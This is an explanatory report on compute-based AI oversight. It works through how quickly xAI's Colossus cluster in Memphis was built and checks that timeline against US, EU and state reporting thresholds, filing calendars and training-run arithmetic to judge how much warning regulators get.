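# What the Months-Long Construction of Frontier AI Clusters Implies for Compute-Based Oversight

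## What is compute-based oversight, and why does building speed matter to it?

Compute-based oversight means using chips, data centres or amounts of computation to decide which AI developers must report to an authority, accept inspection or stop. Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI systems. The rationale is that companies need very large machines to build the most capable AI models, and an authority can find and count these machines far more easily than data, ideas or lines of code. A 2023 US executive order adopted one version by setting a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation above which a legal duty begins.

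In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into Colossus, then one of the largest AI training clusters in the world. The company says this took 122 days. Most proposals for compute-based oversight assume that someone can intervene before a cluster like Colossus finishes training a model. It is hard to judge whether four months leaves enough time for that without some background on what the cluster does.

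### How a cluster trains a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. One chip would need centuries, so the developer splits each step across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results before the next step can start. The chips therefore need a very fast network and usually sit in one place. A training run is the continuous or staged computation that produces a model, and a cluster here means a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run.

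A run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the run for xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) and used the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that saves time, so 100,000 of them peak at about 2 × 10²⁰. At that speed, the Grok 4 run would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Real runs fall short of the theoretical peak. If the chips averaged a third of it, the run would take nearly three months.

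Anyone comparing a cluster's speed with a limit stated in FLOP/s has to check the number format first. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in the less precise 8-bit format, according to specifications listed by the University of Tübingen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives Colossus a speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, when it had grown to 200,000 chips. That is a 16-bit figure, and the same machine's 8-bit speed is roughly double.

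Clusters also mix chips of different makes and generations. The H100-equivalent accounts for this by expressing a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a cluster's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 40,000 newer chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100 count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The world's total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's January 2026 data, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

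IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Amazon's New Carlisle site, run for Anthropic, with an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. Epoch usually adds a fifth for overhead at Amazon sites, which would bring the whole facility to about 1,240 megawatts. Epoch also estimates that AI data centres typically consume 60–80% of their power capacity.

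### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gives the fullest case for compute-based oversight. Its premise is that AI models tend to be more capable when they are trained with more compute. Over the 13 years to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers therefore spent more on bigger clusters, and they kept doing so because more compute kept improving their models. Measured error falls smoothly as compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. If this pattern holds, the few organisations with the largest clusters will tend to have the most capable models.

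Sastry and colleagues think that regulating a model only once it is in use would be inadequate against the most severe risks. A trained model is a file, and running one copy takes far less compute than training did, so a leaked or stolen model can end up on machines that nobody is watching. Some harms could also arise inside the company before any release. Building speed matters because, on this argument, oversight needs to be in place before training finishes. After that, the model may already be easy to copy.

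The paper then gives four properties that make compute a workable handle.

Large compute is *detectable* because a frontier cluster fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. In early 2024 the paper described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts. The record has since passed a thousand, which makes the biggest sites even easier to detect. The paper acknowledges that a determined builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, though probably at a much higher cost.

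Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Two developers also cannot use the same chip-hour. Algorithms are harder to control because a published method is easy to copy and share. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

It is *quantifiable*. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and there is nothing comparable for the talent of a research team.

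Compute also has a *concentrated supply chain*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when the paper appeared. Supply is also slow to expand. Companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders, so a developer that can fit out a building in one summer may still have to wait for the chips.

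Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits and risks of compute-based oversight. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover, though frontier runs also keep getting larger. Specialised models can be dangerous even at small scale. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and central control over compute concentrates power in whoever holds it. Decentralised training, which splits one run across several smaller sites, would weaken detectability in particular. Epoch AI's best guess is that most developers will keep training in single data centres for about two years, because those are growing fast enough.

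The four properties don't account for time. They describe what an authority could find, withhold or count at a given moment, and a cluster built in four months is just as large and countable as one built in two years. The paper notes that building such a facility involves "a complex permitting and power allocation process", and a reader could easily assume that this process takes long enough to give authorities warning. Colossus is an obvious test of that assumption.

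### Chip, site and training run

Discussions of oversight often slide between three things an authority might watch, and each answers a different question.

Tracking *chips* shows who holds how much compute. A registry could record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through every sale, which would put an upper limit on how much computing each owner could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips is a better basis for international verification than looking for data centres, since an actor could spread a secret cluster among the roughly 500 existing data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. But a registry would not show whether ten thousand chips were training a model, running one for customers or sitting in crates.

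Watching the *site* shows where compute is and roughly how much of it there could be. Cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations are visible from above, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate IT power. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. One can then estimate the number of chips from IT power, and FLOP/s from the number of chips, but each step adds error. It is harder to tell who is using the site, because AI companies rent much of their compute under arrangements that are often secret, and several customers can share one building. Similarly, Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer in one country may be working for a client in another. A building full of AI chips may also not be training a model, since most AI compute goes to inference, the work of running finished models for their users.

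Most rules are about the *training run*, which is the hardest of the three to see from outside. A cloud provider bills for chip-hours, so it knows how many each customer has used and can tell a regulator. When a developer runs its own cluster, there is no provider to ask. Monitoring electricity use is a partial substitute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that power monitoring alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured how often it would raise a false alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have since reported error rates for one version of the problem. They found that a power meter at the site can usually tell training from inference, although only in simulation. That is encouraging, but telling training from inference is a narrower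 task than telling it from everything else a large computer might be doing.

A training run's total FLOP is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and Sastry and colleagues call it only a high-level proxy. Even with complete knowledge of the run, somebody would still have to test the model to learn what it can do.

### Warning time

The signs also appear in a certain order. First someone orders chips and arranges for power, then trucks and cooling units arrive at a site, and finally a run begins. Warning time is the period between the first sign an overseer could notice and the moment the cluster can do what the overseer cares about. It starts even if the overseer ignores that sign, such as a public announcement.

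Warning time differs from construction time because both its start and its end can vary. If a chip order is visible before work on the building starts, warning time is longer than the build. If the first sign is a satellite image of a nearly finished site, it is much shorter. When warning time ends depends on the rule. Under a rule about owning a large cluster, it ends when the machine switches on. Under a rule about completing a very large training run, it ends later, perhaps by one to three months based on the Grok 4 arithmetic above.

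Within that interval, an overseer has to notice the project, decide what to do about it and act. Suppose an agency needs two months for each step, and the project is visible from the first day. The agency would finish a year and a half before a two-year project was complete, but about two months after a cluster built on the timetable xAI claims for Colossus came online. These agency figures are invented, and a real authority might be quicker or much slower. Whatever the agency's speed, a shorter build leaves less time for all three steps unless the first sign of the project comes earlier.

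Colossus was not a secret project. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI picked the Memphis site only in June 2024, and by 2 September Musk had announced on X that a cluster of 100,000 H100s was online. In the same post, he said it would double in size within a few months, so anyone who read it knew about the expansion to 200,000 chips before it happened. Musk has posted about the company's clusters often enough that Epoch AI lists his posts among its sources.

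A slow project can be hidden just as a fast one can. Building fast may even make secrecy harder, because it takes large crews and many suppliers, any of whom could reveal the project. Epoch AI counts a few thousand construction workers at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, and notes that vetting them all would be difficult. Burying a cluster or spreading it over small sites would presumably make construction slower and more expensive.

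Hidden clusters and clusters built quickly in public call for different remedies. An authority needs better ways to find a hidden cluster, such as chip records, imagery or informants. If a cluster is built quickly in public, the authority may learn everything it needs from the newspapers but still lack a rule that already applies, or a procedure that can finish before the cluster is running.

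## How fast was Colossus built, and how typical is it?

xAI doesn't say on which dates its count of 122 days starts and stops. xAI claims on its website that others told it the job would take 24 months and that it needed four. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, repeated the 122 days in a press release and applied them to both the building and the supercomputer, again without dates. Other public dates make it possible to work out roughly what the number covers.

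### What the 122 days cover

The 122-day count could end at either of two events. On 22 July 2024 Musk posted that training had started on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, as Tom's Hardware (2024) reported. By 2 September he had announced that the 100,000-chip cluster was online. Counting back 122 days gives a start date of 22 March for the July event and 3 May for the September one. xAI's own timeline starts with groundbreaking in May 2024, which fits only the September ending. Some accounts don't clearly separate the two events. Latitude Media (2025), for example, writes that Colossus began operating in mid-2024 and that xAI got its computing power online in 122 days, which most readers would take to mean that the count ended in July.

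The July post probably greatly overstated how much of the cluster was running. Data Center Dynamics noted that it was unclear how much was online. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, estimated that around 32,000 chips were online, with the rest to follow by the fourth quarter, according to Datatechvibe's *xAI’s Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Epoch AI's figure for 11 August, three weeks after the post, is even lower, at 25,000 chips. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large supercomputers, describes four halls of 25,000 chips each, so xAI may have switched on one hall first.

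NVIDIA also says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Musk gave the same number in remarks quoted in The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*. If training started on 22 July, the first rack arrived around 3 July. The 19 days show how quickly xAI got some of the chips working, but it took another six weeks to reach 100,000.

The start of construction is harder to date. Fortune reports that xAI picked Memphis in June, but the company's timeline has work starting there in May. June may just be when the public found out, as Digital Trends (2024) also dates the announcement to that month. Someone who relied on the announcement would have had three to seven weeks' notice before training started, and nine to thirteen weeks before all 100,000 chips were running.

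| Step | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| xAI chooses the site | May 2024 or earlier, if work began in May; June 2024 in Fortune's account | xAI; Fortune |
| Work starts | May 2024, probably around the 3rd | xAI for the month; the day is 122 days before 2 September |
| Public announcement | June 2024 | Digital Trends |
| First rack arrives | About 3 July 2024 | NVIDIA's 19 days, counted back from 22 July |
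| First chips start training | 22 July 2024 | Musk's post, in Tom's Hardware |
| 25,000 chips running | 11 August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 100,000 chips running | 2 September 2024 | Epoch AI; Musk's post |
| 200,000 chips running | 17 February 2025 | Epoch AI; xAI gives only the month |

The 122-day figure depends most on the 2 September date, which is less certain than it looks. Epoch has more confidence in its Colossus figures than in most others because xAI disclosed the type and number of chips, but a chip count doesn't show how many chips were working on a given day. The power supply is one reason for doubt. Epoch puts the IT power of 100,000 chips at 139 megawatts, and Lockwood's notes list only 8 megawatts of grid power at the site in July, enough for fewer than 6,000 chips. Gas generators had to supply nearly all the rest. Latitude Media counts a dozen or so turbines at the start and at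 least 20 more in 2025. A dozen of the 16-megawatt turbines that Lockwood identifies would have been enough, but he confirms only one of them.

Lockwood also passes on a rumour that the four halls can't run as a single system, though xAI and NVIDIA both describe one interconnected cluster. If the rumour is right, xAI had four separate clusters of 25,000 chips in September 2024, each much less useful for a very large training run than one cluster of 100,000.

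### The second 100,000 chips

xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. Counting from 2 September, that would put 200,000 chips in place by 3 December 2024. Epoch's date is 17 February 2025, which makes the interval 168 days. Epoch thinks its dates for record-size sites are within three months of the truth about 80% of the time, so its data alone can't rule out December.

xAI's own timeline is better evidence against December. It puts the cluster at full scale in February 2025, "276 days from groundbreak". The two advertised periods, 122 and 92 days, add up to only 214, which leaves 62 days that neither covers. The 92 days may measure only the installation of the second batch, after a pause or a period of preparation. They don't seem to cover the whole expansion, because NVIDIA said on 28 October, more than three months before February, that the doubling was already under way.

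xAI took about four months to reach 100,000 chips and a little over nine months to reach 200,000. Both are very fast. An estimate of an overseer's warning time based on adding xAI's two figures would be two months too short.

### What made the speed possible

xAI didn't start with an empty field. It leased a former Electrolux appliance factory, so it already had walls, a floor and a roof. Turning an existing building into a data centre in this way is called a retrofit. "Groundbreak" is a slightly odd word for it.

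Retrofitting accounts for much of the gap between 24 months and four. To estimate when a new data centre will begin operating, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if cooling or power is late. On that assumption, a builder who starts with a finished roof should have chips running in about five months. On the dates above, xAI had its first chips training in less than three months and 100,000 running in four, beating the benchmark by weeks or a couple of months, depending on the milestone. The 150 days are an assumption about typical projects, but they are a fairer comparison than a two-year schedule that may well have included constructing the building.

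Other developers can also start with an existing building if they can find a suitable one. xAI did so again with a warehouse for Colossus 2, its second Memphis cluster. Epoch AI describes a Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, at a Foxconn plant that already has a substation connected. But an existing building doesn't guarantee speed. Epoch's data show Lordstown at zero capacity in October 2025 and still at zero in late February 2026, a longer interval than the whole Colossus build.

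The chips had to be available too. xAI installed 100,000 of them within about two months of the first rack's arrival. Large orders usually involve long waits, so it must have secured the supply beforehand. A rival with enough money and a good position in NVIDIA's queue could do the same.

xAI departed furthest from normal practice in how it powered the site. The local substation could deliver at most 50 megawatts, according to Lockwood, and xAI had asked for 150 in total. Instead of waiting for the grid, the company ran portable generators on gas from a large main at the site. The generators' permits became the subject of a separate dispute.

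Other developers have a strong reason to follow. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares off-grid solar and gas plants with a grid connection, and finds that powering chips sooner is worth more than the differences in energy cost. This result comes from a model, but the industry's behaviour seems to fit it. Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks around 1,000 US data centres, told Latitude Media that after Colossus every data-centre company called its contractors to ask how they could go faster. He also said that ordinary contracts for wind and solar power remain the most common arrangement.

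Developers probably could not all rent turbines at once. In 2025 Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a rental company, owned about 600 megawatts of gas turbines, and roughly 400 megawatts of that served xAI, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). xAI also accounted for 67% of the company's 1,700-megawatt order book. A developer who has to buy new equipment faces a longer wait. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) adds up the procurement times for generators and substation equipment and estimates that a first off-grid data centre would take about 24 months, even with careful ordering. xAI says it was also told to expect 24 months. The next company to try this may therefore have its building and chips ready before it can get a turbine.

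### How long other sites have taken

Two intervals matter for the comparison. The first is the time from the start of work to first operation, when some chips are working, and the second is the time from the start of work to full size or some large milestone on the way. Large sites usually open in stages, and a builder can reach first operation quickly but still take a long time to reach the later point.

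Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling, at between 1 and 3.6 years. These were forecasts, since none of the tracked sites had reached one gigawatt yet, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. In the same month, Epoch AI (2025) reported in a headline that build times "can be 2 years or less".

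The table checks Epoch's 2025 forecasts against the November 2026 edition of its data. Power figures cover IT power only, except for the gigawatt milestone, which is judged after adding Epoch's usual 20–40% for overhead.

| Site | First running capacity in the data | 2025 forecast for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Whole site at 1 GW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 398 MW, June 2025 | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | Yes, by March 2026 |
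| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 239 MW, October 2025 | February 2026 | 946 MW | Yes, by June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 321 MW, October 2025 | March 2026, borderline | 636 MW | Probably not |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 76 MW, October 2025 | May 2026 | Under 473 MW | Probably not |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 105 MW, September 2025 | July 2026 | 824 MW | About there |

The dates and early capacities come from the series Epoch AI published in September 2026, and the latest capacities come from Epoch AI's November ranking. Prometheus has dropped out of the top five in that ranking, so its latest capacity has only an upper limit of 473 megawatts, the capacity of the fifth site.

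Colossus 2 reached its size before the other fast projects did, but later than planned. It passed a gigawatt about 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025, compared with the 12 months xAI had projected. That is still near the fast end of Epoch's range.

Some of the apparent lateness may come from errors in the estimates. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and Prometheus at 676, but both figures were far lower by November. Neither company is likely to have removed that much equipment from a new site, so Epoch probably corrected its numbers, and it may correct them again. Differences of two or three months in these build times are therefore best treated as noise.

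Forecasts for first operation seem to have held up better than those for full size. In November 2025, Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to start running in March 2026 and the whole site to be complete in September 2027. The June 2026 data show the first phase running by mid-April. Completion has slipped to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's November update. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is taking much longer to reach even its first phase. Epoch's entries for the site begin in December 2024, and Epoch expects no working capacity there until January 2028.

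Looking only at sites that got built also introduces bias. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects only half of proposed data centres above 100 megawatts to go ahead, and half of those that do to reach their planned power. Anyone who counted every announcement as a future cluster would raise many false alarms.

### Is Colossus an outlier?

Colossus was atypical in how quickly it began operating. The best evidence that such speed could be repeated comes from Colossus 2, though even that took longer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, counted 119 chillers on the site by 22 August 2025, enough to cool roughly 200 megawatts. They conclude that xAI did in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe 15 months at Abilene.

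That comparison measures how soon a building is ready for chips. SemiAnalysis itself notes a lag before the chips are in use, and Epoch dates Colossus 2's first operation to 19 October, seven and a half months after the purchase. Its first phase was larger than the original Colossus, at 239 megawatts against 139. Even so, xAI needed nearly twice the original's 122 days, despite its experience from the first build and a warehouse to start from.

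Both fast cases also come from one company, which had unusual access to chips and rented power and a high tolerance for conflict with its neighbours. Thomas called xAI's approach the "fastest and worst for the environment". Epoch's series shows no other developer going from a bare start to 100,000 chips in four months. For the largest sites, one to three years to reach a gigawatt remains a better guide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the biggest as going from empty land to operational in under two years.

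Colossus looks much less exceptional when compared with expansions of existing sites. Between 23 December 2025 and 23 March 2026, New Carlisle grew from 626 to 910 megawatts of IT power. That increase of 284 megawatts is twice the size of Colossus in September 2024. The site gained about 220,000 H100-equivalents, more than double the original Colossus. Epoch's dates could be off by months, so the exact pace is uncertain, but other sites show similar jumps. Fairwater Atlanta, for example, roughly doubled between October 2025 and the summer of 2026.

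Amazon had spent much longer preparing the ground, buildings and power for that increase, so an overseer could have watched a large construction project at New Carlisle for a long time before the chips came on. Colossus offered much less warning, because most of the slow work had happened years earlier, when somebody else built a factory, and nothing about the building indicated what it would later contain. An overseer who planned around the average site would have plenty of notice in most cases but very little of a well-supplied retrofit, and one such retrofit is enough to break a rule that depends on early notice.

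The size of the original Colossus limits this worry somewhat. It would no longer be close to the largest site. Even in September 2024, it led in computing capacity but had less IT power than Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had 237 megawatts. Colossus took the lead in power only after it doubled. No one has yet shown that a developer can switch on a gigawatt in four months, and Colossus 2 suggests that a quick start doesn't shorten the rest of the build by as much.

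### How fast the largest site grows

Build times are often confused with the growth rates of the largest sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The record for IT power has doubled about every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year. Power has grown more slowly because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt. By these figures, efficiency at the record sites improves by about 1.4 times a year. An overseer who tracked only electricity would therefore underestimate the growth in computing capacity.

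The seven-month figure is based on ten data points. When Epoch varied them at random within their likely errors, 90% of its simulations gave a growth rate between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which means doubling every five to ten months. Pilz and colleagues found a doubling time of nine months for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. The two results don't show that growth has sped up, because the estimates are uncertain and Pilz and colleagues measured supercomputers, while Epoch measures whole data centres.

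Neither trend shows how long any one site takes to build. The record could double every seven months even if every site took three years, as long as companies started enough large sites early enough. But the trend does affect how long a rule stays matched to the machines it was written for. If an agency took 14 months to draft a rule for the largest existing site, the record would, at that rate, have quadrupled by the time it finished.

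Growth also comes in jumps. Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity of any site in November 2026, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. In its June analysis, Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million in November 2027 and that Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch's entries for both sites begin around the start of 2025, nearly three years before the sites are due to reach those sizes.

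## Would the reporting rules written so far have caught Colossus in time?

One of the reporting rules might have caught Colossus in time if it had ever taken effect. Six rules written or proposed since 2023 use computation thresholds to decide who must report. Two were US federal rules that covered clusters as well as models, and neither is in force. The other four, from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, apply only to models and their developers, so none requires a company to report a new cluster of any size.

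### The two federal rules on clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set two compute thresholds for reporting. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe their current and planned training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The cluster threshold applied only to machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

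The order gave no date for these reports, but it told the Secretary of Commerce to require them within 90 days. On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. That was more than three months before xAI started work in Memphis. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether xAI received the survey or ever reported Colossus. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

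The Commerce Department had meanwhile proposed a permanent system, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, nine days after Musk announced that 100,000 chips were online. The proposal kept both thresholds but dropped the condition about a single data centre and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Companies would file a notice every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, covering anything they planned to do in the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions from Commerce. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours of work a year.

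The proposed rule never became law. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal that November, and the executive order behind it was revoked two months later.

### Was Colossus large enough to count?

That depends on the number format, which the proposal doesn't specify. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s peak at 0.99 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 1% below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic they reach 1.98 × 10²⁰, almost double it.

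The proposal's wording supports either reading. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip offers, which favours 8-bit. But the limit applies to performance "for AI training", and most developers in 2024 still trained mainly in 16-bit. Commerce resolved a similar ambiguity by excluding sparsity, a shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation, and it could have specified the number format in the same sentence.

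On the 16-bit reading, xAI was about 1,100 chips short of the reporting threshold in September 2024 and would have crossed it only as it expanded. On the 8-bit reading, the threshold is about 50,500 chips. Colossus passed that number between 11 August, when Epoch AI counts 25,000 chips, and 2 September.

Whether the proposal would have covered Colossus also depends on what counts as a single cluster. The proposal covered machines "transitively connected" by a fast network, meaning that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. If the rumour about Colossus's four halls is right and no such chain joined them, each hall would have reached only 0.49 × 10²⁰ operations per second even at 8-bit, and none would have counted. A company could also arrange this deliberately by keeping the links between halls below 300 gigabits per second,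 but training would be slower.

### The proposed calendar and the Memphis build

If the proposal had been in force throughout 2024 and Commerce had used the 8-bit reading, xAI's notice would have depended on when the company made its plan.

xAI had plausibly decided on the cluster by 15 April, since a company that starts building in early May has probably been planning for at least a few weeks. If so, it would have had to report the cluster in that day's filing, which covered plans up to 15 October. Commerce would then have known 18 days before work began and 140 days before all 100,000 chips were running.

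If xAI made the decision on 16 April or later, the first notice would have been due on 15 July, seven days before the first chips started training and 49 days before the full cluster was online. Even if Commerce had sent its questions the same day, xAI could have taken until 14 August to answer. The proposal allowed another 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven more to answer follow-up questions. If xAI had used all of that time, it would have finished answering on 4 September, two days after the cluster came online.

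For a fast project, the wait until the next filing date matters more than the six-month look-ahead. Filing dates are up to 92 days apart, so a company that goes from decision to working cluster in 122 days would give Commerce between 30 and 122 days of warning, depending on the day it decided. Even a two-year project would appear in a filing only three to six months before the cluster is finished, if the duty to report starts only when the company is about to acquire it. Commerce could have got much earlier notice of slow projects by treating the start of construction as "developing" a cluster, which the text seems to allow.

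The second 100,000 chips would have been easier to catch in time. The filing due on 15 October 2024 covered plans up to the following April, so Commerce would have had 125 days' notice before the date Epoch gives for the full 200,000. Musk had announced the expansion on X before that filing was due.

A deadline tied to the decision to build would have suited fast projects better than a quarterly calendar. If the company had to report within two weeks of that decision, Commerce would have had at least 108 of the 122 days left. But Commerce could have used the extra time only to ask questions and prepare, because the proposal contained no approval step. xAI could have kept building while Commerce read its answers.

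### Rules that apply to models and developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

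The European Commission's *Article 52* (official text as of July 2026) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the second condition, notice can be due before training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that developers allocate their chips in advance, so they should estimate a model's total compute before the main run starts. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

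A notice should state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines don't mention the cluster's location or size among the things a notice should include. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must also keep documentation on the computing resources and energy they used, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. An official could learn something about a cluster from this documentation, but only by asking about a model.

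None of this applied when xAI built Colossus. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. For models that were on the EU market before the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. That would include Grok 4, released in July 2025, if xAI offered it in Europe straight away.

The EU rule can apply to a training run in Memphis because it covers foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model the developer keeps for its own research. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. However, the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to others.

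California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the 10²⁶ line. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes the first run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer is therefore subject to the law from the first day of a large run, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun.

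Most of the duties in SB 53 concern what a developer publishes about its safety practices and new models. Developers report accidents to the state after they happen. The bill gives them 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits to win over the bill's opponents, according to the same analysis.

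New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers have to register from November. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, largely tracks the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It adds a yearly independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. Those 90 days are three-quarters of the time xAI says it took to build Colossus.

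Registration at least gives a state a list of companies to watch and their addresses, but a new company that builds quickly could still be missing from it. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company can spend billions of its investors' money on chips well before it earns that much. xAI had publicly announced itself only about a year before it built Colossus.

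| Rule | Cluster threshold | Model threshold | Notice to an authority | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | Plans, runs and clusters; no date in the order | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | Over 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Quarterly, covering the next six months | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | None | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross | In force |
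| California SB 53 | None | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Incidents within 15 days; no notice of a run | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration and incidents; no notice of a run | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Largely follows California | Disclosure statement and incidents; no notice of a run | Takes effect January 2027 |

### How quickly a cluster crosses the lines

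For rules about models, warning time also depends on how long a run takes to reach the threshold. The European Commission gives a formula for a run's total compute, C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. Rearranging it gives the length of the run:

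L = C ÷ (N × H × U)

100,000 H100s can do about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, assuming 40% utilisation and the guidelines' figure of 989 × 10¹² operations per second for each chip's 16-bit peak. At that rate, they reach 10²⁵ operations in just under three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days.

| Cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s (Colossus, August 2024) | 12 days | 117 days | 585 days |
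| 100,000 H100s (Colossus, September 2024) | 2.9 days | 29 days | 146 days |
| 200,000 H100s (Colossus, February 2025) | 1.5 days | 15 days | 73 days |
| 1.1 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2) | 6.4 hours | 2.7 days | 13 days |

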